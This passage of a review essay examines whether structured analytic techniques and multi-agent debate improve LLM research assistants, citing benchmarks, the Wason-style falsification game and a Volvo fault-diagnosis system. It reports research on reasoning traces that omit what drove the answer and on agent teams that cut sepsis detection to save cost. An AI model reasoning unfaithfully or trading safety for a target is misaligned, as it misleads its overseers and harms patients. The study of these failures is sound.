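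One likely reason is that a scientific case asked for a single hypothesis, while an analytical case allowed as many as the model wanted. Brainstorming and similar techniques produce many candidates, which is little help when the model may submit only one. But the cases also differ in their evidence. An accident record has timestamps, instrument readings and maintenance logs that can go into a chronology or an ACH matrix. A scientific case reads like a literature survey, and the "evidence" the model had to supply was a plan for future experiments, so there was less to put in a matrix. Asking for one hypothesis on the accident cases and several on the scientific ones would separate these explanations, and the experiment would be easy to run.

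The marks out of 5 were less favourable. Only Sonnet 4.6 improved, two models stayed level, and 12 fell, none by more than 0.13. Zhong and colleagues trust the pairwise ratings more, because the judge gave nearly everything a high mark (in the scientific domains, at least 95 percent of marks were 4 or above). That is a good reason to distrust small differences in marks, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the differences were declines.

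### Candidate compression

Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' intermediate work to find out what had gone wrong. In several cases, particularly when using the techniques, a model had found a number of plausible explanations but left most of them out of its answer. They call this candidate compression. For example, a model investigating a server outage might consider a memory leak, a deadlock, an expired certificate and a bad configuration change, then submit only the memory leak, so the reader can't tell that it considered the others.

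Some of the techniques may encourage this, because ACH ranks the hypotheses, and both devil's advocacy and the premortem start from a "leading hypothesis". A model that runs them in sequence could easily carry one candidate forward and drop the rest. The judge's instructions may also have hidden some of the damage, since they include the line "Fewer well-grounded hypotheses beat many loosely grounded ones."

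Still, the evidence that compression caused the losses is weak. It comes from a few logs, with no count of how many candidates each model dropped. Compression also can't count as a mistake in the scientific domains, where models lost the most, because the task there required a single hypothesis.

In the financial cases, marks for grounding fell by 0.20, and 13 of the 15 models lost some. These marks measure whether a hypothesis rests on facts in the case. Marks for breadth fell by only 0.04 on average, though they should have fallen most if models were dropping good candidates. The problem may instead be that a model running several techniques in a row works more from its own earlier text than from the original record.

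Kimi K2.5 is the most extreme example. On the financial cases, the techniques raised its mark for insight from 3.09 to 3.40 but lowered its mark for grounding from 4.52 to 3.66. In head-to-head comparisons on the same cases, its rating rose by 207 points. The same judge rated the new answers much better when it compared them with other answers, but worse when it marked them alone. Someone who wants bold ideas to investigate might agree with the comparisons, while someone who has to defend a report to a regulator would probably agree with the separate marks.

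HypoArena's results don't show which verdict is right, because the benchmark never checks whether a hypothesis is true. The judge assessed the quality of each answer's reasoning from the case. For the accident cases, the instructions for writing the reference answers even called for hypotheses that differed from the official cause. Testing for truth would take little extra work, since investigators published a cause for most of the accidents and a judge could check whether the model listed that cause.

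Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order as Seed 2.0 Pro did, though they agreed with it much less in biomedicine. A second judge model also produced nearly the same ranking, though it disagreed with Seed 2.0 Pro on a third of individual comparisons. But neither check compared a model's answers with and without the techniques, so neither confirms the changes in the table.

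In HypoArena, models using the techniques did several passes of work and the baseline did one, so the extra computation might explain a gain but is less likely to explain a loss. Each model also chose its own mix of the 12 techniques, so a useful assumptions check could have been cancelled out by a harmful ACH matrix, or the reverse. HypoArena appears to be the only published test to include both, and it does not score them separately.

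### Choosing tests that could prove a guess wrong

The central idea of ACH, looking for evidence against a hypothesis, has been tested more cleanly, in a test that goes back to a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed a narrower rule and kept proposing sets that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. They learned little because the answer was always yes. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule.

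Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game for language models. In one version, the starting numbers are −9, 55 and −71, and four rules fit them, including "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3". Suppose the second is correct and a model guesses the first. Proposing 3, 5, 7 gets a yes and teaches it nothing. Proposing 4, 6, 8 also gets a yes, but this time the model learns that the numbers needn't be odd. Each model had 45 turns to guess and test, in 80 games. The researchers measured confirmation bias, as Wason had, by

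I:C = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that fit it.

A low ratio means that a model mostly proposed tests it expected to pass. All eleven models scored below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. (Three Qwen models count twice, because they ran both with and without writing out their reasoning.)

The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, "think in opposites," they told the model to take one property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. In the second, "dual goal," the model looked for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Each answer then named the rule that the numbers fit, so a set that failed one rule satisfied the other.

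| | Success, no remedy | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that wrote out reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that did not | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42 to 56 percent, is the average for the six models that reasoned in writing. Both remedies helped those models, but the dual goal made the others worse, perhaps because they had to keep track of two rules without writing out their reasoning. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73 to 78 percent, a gain of four games out of 80.

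Confirmation bias explains only part of the difference between models. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often when it wrote out its reasoning (41 percent, against 33 percent without doing so), although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Among the reasoning models, the dual goal raised the average ratio from 0.30 to 0.65 and thinking in opposites only to 0.46. Yet both led to nearly the same success rate.

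The game also favours the remedies because its hidden rules were generally broad, like Wason's, so tests that contradicted the guess were usually the informative ones. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a 1987 argument by Klayman and Ha that testing what you expect to be true is sometimes the right strategy. When the truth is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can still fail. If the hidden rule were "all prime" and the guess "all odd", proposing 9, 15, 21 would expose the mistake. In research, it is rarely clear whether the truth is broader or narrower than the guess, so an assistant should run both kinds of test. If the hypothesis is that a cleaning contractor causes hospital infections, the assistant should look for infections in hospitals without that contractor, but also for hospitals that use the contractor and have no infections.

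The researchers trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed under the opposites instruction, then removed the instruction to see whether the habit would last. The trained models did better on new number rules. They also improved at a different puzzle, in which a model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on, although putting the instruction back in the prompt helped more.

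The last test used hard mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. On one set, the trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60 percent of the problems, compared with 33 percent for the untrained one. The 32-billion-parameter model gained much less, and chance could explain its improvement. The models didn't need to look for counter-evidence because they were told when an answer was wrong, so the training may have taught the smaller model a more general tendency to try something else.

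These results support one part of Heuer's advice for ACH, which is to ask what you would expect to see if a hypothesis were false and then look for it. They are not evidence for or against scoring a finished matrix by counting minuses, because the models in the game were choosing what evidence to collect.

### Single steps of the techniques

*Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) comes closest to testing ACH's rating step, in a case study of the American cruiser Vincennes. In July 1988 the ship's captain had to decide whether a radar contact was a civilian aircraft or an attacking fighter, and the ship shot down an Iranian airliner. A philosopher had already set out the evidence and the rival hypotheses by hand. In 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT 4 rate which statements were consistent with one another, and concluded that it did better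 than people. This is encouraging for a step that people find tedious, but it is only one case, and a famous one that the model may have learned about in training.

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, a measure that HypoArena lacks. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared a range of instructions with a plain control, using about 460 scored results for each. One instruction combined imagined scenarios with a premortem, one had the model reflect on the case for yes and the case for no, and another told it to start from the base rate, which is the prior that ACH leaves out. The first two lowered the error score by 0.004 and the third by 0.007, and chance could explain all three. For the premortem combination, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.016 to a worsening of about 0.007. The prompts could therefore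 have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely for the models tested. After correction for the number of comparisons, no instruction made forecasts reliably better or worse.

These instructions affect how a model reasons about a question it has already been given. The remedies in the number game changed what information the model gathered, which may be why they helped more. Xiao and Yu's results offer some support for this explanation, since the models that gained most from the instruction to seek counter-evidence included those that had been failing to find or open it.

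Models may also fail to complete a long procedure. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gave models tools for recording each hypothesis, attaching results to it, and closing it as supported, refuted or dormant. All the models could use the individual tools, but the weaker ones proposed fewer hypotheses and rarely refined them. In one run, a model proposed three hypotheses, carried out the calculations, and never connected the results to any of them. The study had only three runs per model, but the failure resembles that of the British analysts who skipped steps of ACH. Developers shouldn't assume that a model has followed a procedure just because its output has all the headings.

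*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks documents into claims, evidence and assumptions, and a person decides which of its suggestions to accept. The evaluation used four professionals and three worked scenarios. It can show whether people find such a structure useful to inspect and revise, but it did not test whether they reached better conclusions.

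### Critics and debates among models

Developers can easily set up devil's advocacy by running several copies of a language model and telling one to attack the others' answer. In experiments with people, an assigned advocate seemed to be better than no challenge but worse than someone who really disagreed. The role might be easier for a model to play well because it doesn't risk embarrassing colleagues, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main ways that teams of AI agents fail, along with reinforcing one another's errors and reaching a false consensus.

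Debate looks good when compared with one answer from one model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four question sets. The fourth set was simple arithmetic, which the models already got right.

But three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers also asked each model the same question nine times independently and took the most common answer. Debate had no advantage over this voting method, and on one set of questions voting scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text, because the agents reread one another's arguments. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses that largely cancelled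 out.

Voting is a strong competitor because it can improve accuracy without any discussion. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is right about 73 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers that to about 27 percent. Voting also doesn't help with questions that a model gets wrong every time, like the 23 out of 100 in Mehta and Datta's experiment. A critic ought to be useful on those questions.

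A second fair comparison is between debate and a model revising its answer alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with three small models, and self-correction matched or beat debate for all of them on one hard set of questions. The worst case for debate was on difficult arithmetic problems, where Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7 percent with one attempt, 48.3 percent when it revised alone and 20.7 percent after debating copies of itself. The debate also used more than twice as much text.

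Developers can misread a debate between models because models often change their answers without any influence from each other. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and examined the ones they disagreed on. When each copy reconsidered its answer without information about the others, 37 percent of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same at that step, 29 percent switched to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' choices but not their reasons. These changes included both corrections and new errors, but corrections outnumbered new errors when one of the copies had the right answer.

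Agreement at the end of a debate can also mislead. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, and examined the internal activity of models that had given up their own answer under pressure from a unanimous majority. As these models stated the majority's answer, they still represented the middle step behind their original one (Spain, in this example). This held in all four models when the researchers hid the earlier answer, so the models could work the step out again from the question. With the earlier answer in view, one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, barely represented the step. Information that could have corrected the group was thus sometimes still present in the models but never reached the discussion, and a count of votes would have shown complete agreement. These results do not establish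 that the models secretly disagreed.

Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether debate should work. According to the summary in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved that a debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct seed. Choi and colleagues argued that when identical agents exchange information on equal terms, the process is a martingale, meaning the group's expected belief is the same after the debate as before it. The two results assume different starting conditions. Identical agents have no particular reason to move towards the truth, but a group with one well-founded answer can do so if it gives that answer enough weight.

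Both results suggest making the agents different, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for teams of identical agents. This agrees with the human experiments, in which groups did best when someone started with a different view.

Training may also make critics more useful. *MADA-RL* (2026) trained compact models in pairs, one to generate answers and the other to criticise them. Removing the debate lowered their accuracy by 5.2 points, a larger drop than for any of the models trained in other ways. The training had evidently taught them to work as a pair, though the drop doesn't show that the pair would be more accurate than an equal amount of voting.

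### Critics without authority

All these debates concern questions with a known answer, usually a short one. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested critics on longer projects, in which one agent acted as project manager and divided the work of building software among eight coding agents. One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis and each treatment cost $4,000, so treating the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would already cost an average of $1,080 per patient.

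Teams tended to save money at the expense of patients. Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent doing the whole project, and the share was about 35 points lower for teams running two versions of Claude Opus. With two other Claude models, teams and single agents differed little.

The researchers then added reviewers in three arrangements: a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. They ran each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six combinations reliably closed the gap, either in this project or in a second one, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

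The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis project, and on the recommender for every model but one. Either measure alone worked less consistently.

According to records of the agents' work, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. This may explain why teams did worse. Pooled across models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, spotted the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.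 The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the recommender project.

The experiment used only Claude models and doesn't show that reviewers fail to catch factual errors. It also measured a trade-off between two goals, so a team that caught fewer cases was also cheaper and hadn't necessarily reasoned badly. The result suggests that telling an agent to criticise may accomplish little if nobody has to act on the criticism. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, agents responded to their AI reviewers' objections by adding caveats.

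## Systems that use the techniques and the design choices they face

Developers built the techniques into tools before better experiments had been done. Most of these tools come with a worked example as evidence, but few come with a comparison against the same model working without the technique.

### Roberts's tools for single techniques

Scott Roberts, who teaches cyber security at Utah State University, thinks analysts skip structured techniques because they are slow, hard to learn and work best in teams. In his conference talk *LLM SATs FTW* (2025), he described web tools that let one analyst run a technique with a language model instead of a team.

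For ACH, the analyst types in a question, and the model lists hypotheses. Roberts tested this by asking who had hidden a backdoor in XZ, a compression program that many Linux computers use. According to Product on Purpose, one query per hypothesis then produces evidence for and against it, and further queries score that evidence from −5 to +5. The tool totals the scores for each hypothesis and exports a spreadsheet, which the analyst corrects before deciding.

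Splitting the work into many queries is probably the best part of the design, because a model that writes a whole matrix at once can pick its answer first and fill in the cells to match. Roberts also leaves the decision to the analyst, as Heuer did. But the model gathers evidence for one hypothesis at a time, a habit Heuer's row-by-row rating was meant to break. The total includes support as well as contradiction, which is closer to probability theory than counting only contradictions, but it also depends on how many items the model writes. Six items at +2 give a hypothesis 12 points, while three items at +3 give its rival 9. The steps Roberts lists include no search, so unless the analyst adds evidence, the matrix contains only what the model learned in training.

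For the key assumptions check, the analyst uploads a finished report and the model lists what the report takes for granted. Roberts tried it on a 2025 report by Strider Technologies about North Korean IT workers abroad. The tool returned 30 assumptions of "varying quality", according to a summary of Roberts's companion post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*. Some of the examples on the slides aren't really assumptions. For instance, "North Korean IT workers are using false identities and front companies" looks like one of the report's findings. An assumption behind that finding might be that two companies with the same address have the same owner.

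The model also missed connections between distant parts of the report, because Roberts had to split the text to fit the model's limits. Newer models accept much longer documents, so this problem has probably shrunk. The tool lists assumptions but leaves out the steps in which people ask how each one could fail and which ones the judgment depends on. Roberts reports no accuracy test for either tool and says that language models don't replace analysts.

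### Published instruction sets

Other developers publish the techniques as text files that a model reads before it starts work. *Structured Analysis Skill for Claude Code* is a free set of these files for Anthropic's coding agent. It covers 18 techniques, including ACH, the key assumptions check and devil's advocacy. The model uses a 14-question checklist to choose techniques for the user's problem and collects evidence from the conversation, the user's files and the web. It passes each technique to a subagent, a copy of the model with its own context. Brainstorming and the assumptions check run first, followed by ACH. Each subagent saves its full work in a file and returns only a short summary.

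This approach keeps much more of the original procedure than Roberts's tools do. Its ACH matrix marks evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral, and the output includes a sensitivity note. It selects the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, so it also keeps the original rule of ignoring supporting evidence when scoring. The summaries save space, but they add another step at which the model can drop a good hypothesis, a failure that Zhong and colleagues called candidate compression.

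The instructions also add three layers of checking, ending with a review by the user. *Structured Analysis Skill*, an adapted copy of the instructions, lists eight checks that the model runs on its own draft, including a scan for anchoring and a quality score from 1 to 5. A model that has anchored on an early lead may not notice this when it reviews its own work, and neither set of instructions reports how often the scan catches a real case.

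The evidence for the original set is a long sample analysis of the mobile games market with 62 cited items. Readers can judge the quality of that analysis, but not whether the techniques improved it. Hack23's *Intelligence Analysis Techniques Skill*, written for analyzing Swedish politics, describes its techniques as "proven methodologies" that reduce cognitive bias, but the experiments with people don't support that description of ACH.

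### A fault-finding system for heavy vehicles

When one of Volvo Autonomous Solutions' driverless trucks stops unexpectedly, an engineer may get only a brief ticket, sometimes with a guess at the cause, and a recording of several gigabytes. In early trials, a single AI agent tended to adopt the guess or settle on the first plausible explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this.

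The system works in these steps:

1. An intake agent rewrites the ticket so that it contains only symptoms, and stores any guess separately.
2. Ordinary software and a model condense the recording into a timeline.
3. Four AI analysts study the timeline in separate sessions. One draws fault trees, which break a failure down into the events that could combine to cause it. Another asks a chain of "why" questions, and also compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. The other two trace the program code and look for recent changes to it.
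4. If the ticket contained a guess, a fifth analyst receives it and must look for evidence on both sides.
5. One agent merges overlapping hypotheses and another rates them. A formula then ranks them, giving extra credit to those that several analysts reached independently.

The methods come from engineering rather than intelligence analysis, but they share features with structured analytic techniques. Analysts consider rival hypotheses, every hypothesis must have an entry for counter-evidence, and a separate evaluator tests the prevailing theory. The system omits the matrix for rating each item of evidence against every hypothesis. Instead, the rating agent judges each hypothesis as a whole on five criteria.

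Seegers and colleagues compared the system with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tools. They checked whether each system's hypotheses for 12 solved incidents pointed to the code that engineers had fixed.

| Located the faulty code, out of 12 | System, first hypothesis | Single agent, first hypothesis | System, top three | Single agent, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
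| Right module | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Right file | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Right function | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

With three hypotheses allowed, the system did better than the single agent on four incidents, worse on two and equally well on six. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69 percent of the time. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, against $0.94 for the single agent. For the same money, the company could have run the single agent about nine times and looked for agreement among the answers, which nobody tested. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the structure caused the gain.

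### Receiving the question

The first choice is how to handle the user's suspicion about the cause. In one Volvo incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some reruns it drove onto the ramp. The person who filed the ticket had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. But the truck's software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the overspeed had switched the search off. The single agent's three hypotheses all followed the reporter's theory and missed this fault. In the larger system, an analyst that had not been given the theory connected the overspeed to the missing search.

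In another incident, deleting the reporter's guess would have been a mistake. Only the isolated evaluator, which received that guess, produced the hypothesis that both of Volvo's expert raters scored 5 out of 5. It therefore makes sense to send the guess to one agent and only the symptoms to the rest, which takes one extra agent run.

This works only if the rewriting is correct. The intake agent had to keep the fact that the truck exceeded its limit while removing the claim about why. Seegers and colleagues warn that a theory phrased as an observation could get past the intake agent and reach everyone. The instruction set for Claude Code takes nearly the opposite approach by default. Claude Code reads the earlier conversation and uses the user's suspected causes as competing explanations, though it first asks the user to confirm its reading.

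A developer can't avoid models that are swayed by leading wording just by choosing the one with the best test scores. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most when the wording pushed them towards a particular conclusion.

### Generating hypotheses

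If one copy of a model lists all the hypotheses, the first may influence the rest. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* recommends starting five agents on different theories of a software fault, because exploring one theory biases what comes after it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* suggests the same use for a feature that gives each agent its own context. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it uses significantly more computation than a single session. Neither page reports a measurement of whether separate agents reduce this bias.

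The Volvo results offer modest support. At least one of two expert raters accepted a top-three hypothesis in nine incidents, and several analysts had contributed to that hypothesis in eight of them. But the analysts were copies of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different models would be, though giving them different methods probably helps.

If a list of candidate answers is too short, it may leave out the correct one, which later checking cannot recover. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested systems that investigate cyber threats with several detection tools, some of which gave corrupted results. In one test, two tools were wrong in the same way, and a statistical method for estimating each tool's reliability rated both as reliable. The two candidates sent for checking then included the correct answer only 60 percent of the time.

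ACH also treats hypotheses as rivals, although causes can combine. *Competing Hypotheses*, a practitioner's account of a software test that fails occasionally, points out that a timing fault may appear only when the server is short of resources. Three investigators who each try to disprove the others could all be partly right. The list of hypotheses should therefore allow for combinations. It should also record how often each kind of cause has occurred before, which the Volvo system does not use as a rating criterion.

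### Searching

Giving agents separate contexts is less useful if they all read the same evidence. In Volvo's earlier version, each analyst searched the recording independently, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Extracting the evidence once for all of them cut that cost by more than half. But the extraction looks for deviations from normal behaviour, so a fault that leaves no visible anomaly, such as a message that never arrived, may be missing from the timeline they all start from. The analysts can still query the recording, which reduces this risk. For a web assistant, a reasonable compromise is to share the pages already found but require each agent to run at least one search of its own.

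The wording of searches also affects what a system finds. *ManiScope* (2026), a system for investigating cryptocurrency manipulation, uses some subagents to look for support for the user's hypotheses and sceptical ones to look for counter-evidence and innocent explanations. The sceptical searches should help a model that puts the suspected answer into its queries, but not one that ignores or misjudges the contrary pages it finds. Xiao and Yu's instruction to seek counter-evidence did not help every model, so developers should test it on the model they use and log which pages that model finds and opens.

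An assistant also needs to store the explanations it isn't currently pursuing. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stored intelligence reports in trees and attached each new report to the most relevant line of investigation. The models of that time still reasoned superficially about the plots in the reports. The system took the largest chain of events as its main result, which favours the theory with the most documents.

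Finally, the assistant must decide when to stop. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, tends to think too long, so Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers an instruction that tells it to "choose an approach and commit to it" and to reconsider only if new information directly contradicts its reasoning. This is sensible for a coding task that ends with a quick test, but in research, a model that has committed to an explanation may not look for the information that would contradict it. A safer rule would let the assistant stop only after it has searched for evidence against its leading hypothesis and read at least one relevant page on each serious rival.

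### Rating the evidence

Probability theory supports using likelihoods rather than consistency ratings. The main practical objection is that people tire of estimating so many, but this doesn't apply to a model, which can supply 200 of them. It is less certain that the model's estimates would be good, and no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of rating in an AI research assistant.

Models seem to need help combining evidence. In the cyber-threat study, models without added verification appeared mostly to count how many tools agreed. When they declined to answer on corrupted evidence, 94 percent of their explanations cited conflict between the tools, even when three of the four agreed. When they accepted a corrupted result, 95 percent of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed.

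Counting sources goes wrong when they copy one another. Suppose three web pages support an answer, one contradicts it, and each page is four times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true than if it is false. With equal priors and independent pages, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 16 to 1 in favour. If the three supporting pages repeat one press release, the odds are 4 ÷ 4, or even. An assistant should therefore group pages by their original source before it rates them.

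Ordinary software should do the arithmetic. The cyber-threat system gave its models a trust score computed from the tools' reliability. In all 307 escalated cases in which the full version adopted the corrupted answer, the score had favored the right one. A fixed rule that used the same score never made this mistake. The full version also showed the models a combined probability derived from the corrupted results, and the models deferred to it because it looked like a single confident summary.

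Software can't correct bad inputs, though. Volvo's formula combined ratings from a model, and across all 36 hypotheses its scores correlated at 0.02 with the experts' ratings. Seegers and colleagues had not designed the scores for comparison between incidents, but a reader could easily mistake such a number for a probability. Asking several copies of the model for each likelihood and averaging their answers should remove some of the noise, as averaging did for human analysts, but it won't remove errors that all the copies share.

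### Challenge

A challenger that searches for evidence can do more than one that only comments on a draft. In one incident, a truck tilted its trailer during a safety test, stopped, and after a remote restart finished emptying its load with the trailer still tilted. The person who reported the incident suspected that the test location was the cause. While trying to disprove this, Volvo's isolated evaluator found that the restart had created a new safety guard, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. Three analysts who were never given the reporter's theory reached the same explanation as the evaluator.

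Agreement between agents is a poor substitute for having them challenge each other's hypotheses. Volvo's system ranks a hypothesis higher when more analysts agree on it, so in the overspeed incident the hypothesis that matched the fix came third because only one analyst had found it. A system could keep agreement as one signal and also flag any hypothesis with strong evidence and a single supporter. Osmani's agents message one another to disprove each other's theories, but each message also exposes the other agents to the sender's early lead. The agents should write down their own conclusions before the discussion starts.

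The objections must also have consequences. Volvo's analysts must fill in the counter-evidence field for each hypothesis, but they can enter "none found". The Claude Code instruction set goes further. If its self-critique finds a serious weakness, the system automatically collects more evidence and reruns up to three techniques before giving the user the report.

One of its triggers is badly chosen, however. When the evidence for and against a hypothesis is more unbalanced than two to one, the model looks for sources on the weaker side. But if a hypothesis is true, an unbiased search will often return eight items for it and one against, so forcing a balance would make true claims look doubtful. It would be better to trigger this step when the assistant has never searched for evidence against its conclusion.

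### The report

The short report that most users want gives one answer, whereas Volvo's system lists its three top-ranked hypotheses. One expert accepted a hypothesis in nine incidents, and in seven of them the top-ranked one was acceptable. The stricter expert accepted a hypothesis in only four incidents. In two of those, the first acceptable one was ranked second or third, so a one-answer report would have given that expert no acceptable explanation.

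A disproved hypothesis can save the next investigator from repeating the work. But long lists of rejected hypotheses bury the answer, and Heuer knew that readers may seize on a rejected alternative. A short table after the main conclusion would be enough. It could list each rejected hypothesis with its probability, the strongest evidence against it and what finding would revive it.

The system's report should include the evidence as well as the hypotheses. In two incidents, neither expert accepted any of the system's hypotheses, but both said the timeline narrowed the search to the right area. Two engineers and two AI judges gave the timelines 48 ratings in total and never rated one misleading. The raters already knew the correct fix, so hindsight may have made the timelines look more helpful than they would be in a live investigation.

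### Whether a matrix shows how the model reasoned

Jansen and Pehlke (2025) argue in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* that putting a model inside a standard procedure turns opaque inference into "transparent, auditable decision traces". In one of their systems, agents playing different stakeholders rate options against weighted criteria, and software computes the totals. Jansen and Pehlke accept that the model's own reasoning stays hidden. So a reader can check how the totals follow from the ratings, but not why the model chose those ratings.

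The documentation of the Claude Code instruction set contains a neat illustration. Its sample matrix asks who carried out a ransomware attack, with C for consistent, I for inconsistent and N for neutral:

| Evidence | State-backed group | Criminal syndicate | Insider | Copycat with leaked tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control servers used in the attack | C | C | N | C |
| Language of the ransom note | I | C | N | C |
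| Attack on a holiday | C | C | I | C |
| No stolen data | I | N | C | N |

The sample's conclusion is that the criminal syndicate is most plausible because it has the fewest inconsistencies. But the copycat has identical ratings in every row, so nothing in the matrix favours the syndicate. Something outside the matrix must have decided between them, perhaps the fact that syndicates commit more such attacks. A careful reader can discover from the matrix that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not where it came from.

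Research on written reasoning suggests that this may happen often. In one common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question, then check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. It also cites a 2026 test of 12 open models, whose reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected what drove the answer, 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

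*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. An ACH matrix is therefore least likely to contribute to the answer when the question is easy or the model has already formed a view. All this research concerns free-form reasoning, so applying it to matrices is an inference.

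Developers can check whether a matrix produced an assistant's answer. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors a model called decisive and observes whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. For a matrix, the tester would alter the row that decides the ranking. In the signup example, the tester would tell a fresh copy of the assistant that the region in E4 had received the new form after all. If the assistant still prefers the price cut and now finds fault with another row, the matrix didn't produce its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related method from earlier research, in which researchers shortened a model's written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it.

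Developers can also make the conclusion depend on the matrix. Separate copies of the model fill in the cells without knowing which hypothesis is ahead, and software computes the ranking from the cells. The copies may still make the same errors. Even a matrix that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning has some value, because each cell contains a claim that a person can compare with the source. For example, an editor can check whether the region kept the old form without knowing how the model reached its conclusion.

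This value depends on people checking, and there is little evidence on how they use such displays. Four professionals tried GroundWork, the system built by Vink and colleagues. They cared about an item's role in the argument and about its standing, such as how recent or authoritative it was, and they sometimes found the fixed structure too rigid. The study didn't test whether they caught errors.

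The Volvo experts gave the same explanation identical scores only 31 percent of the time, even though they used the same scale and could see the correct fix. A US Air Force intelligence unit raises a similar concern in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. It asks how anyone could verify that a model's output meets the standards in Directive 203, since models can invent sources and answer the same input differently.

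### Designing a fair test

A good experiment would give an AI research assistant questions with known answers and plant a misleading lead in each, either in the user's request or at the top of the first search results. Invented worlds like Xiao and Yu's stop the model from answering from memory. Solved incidents are more realistic, and Volvo's researchers kept the answer from leaking by giving the system the program code from just before the fix. Using both would be best.

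Each question would go to two versions of the assistant, one with the technique and one without, both with the same compute budget. If the technique uses nine times as much compute as a single run, the plain version should run nine times and return the most common answer, so that any difference in results isn't due to extra compute. Graders should see only the final answer, since a neat matrix might impress them even if the answer is wrong.

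The number of questions depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose the plain assistant gives a wrong answer 30 percent of the time and the technique cuts this to 20 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases per arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293,

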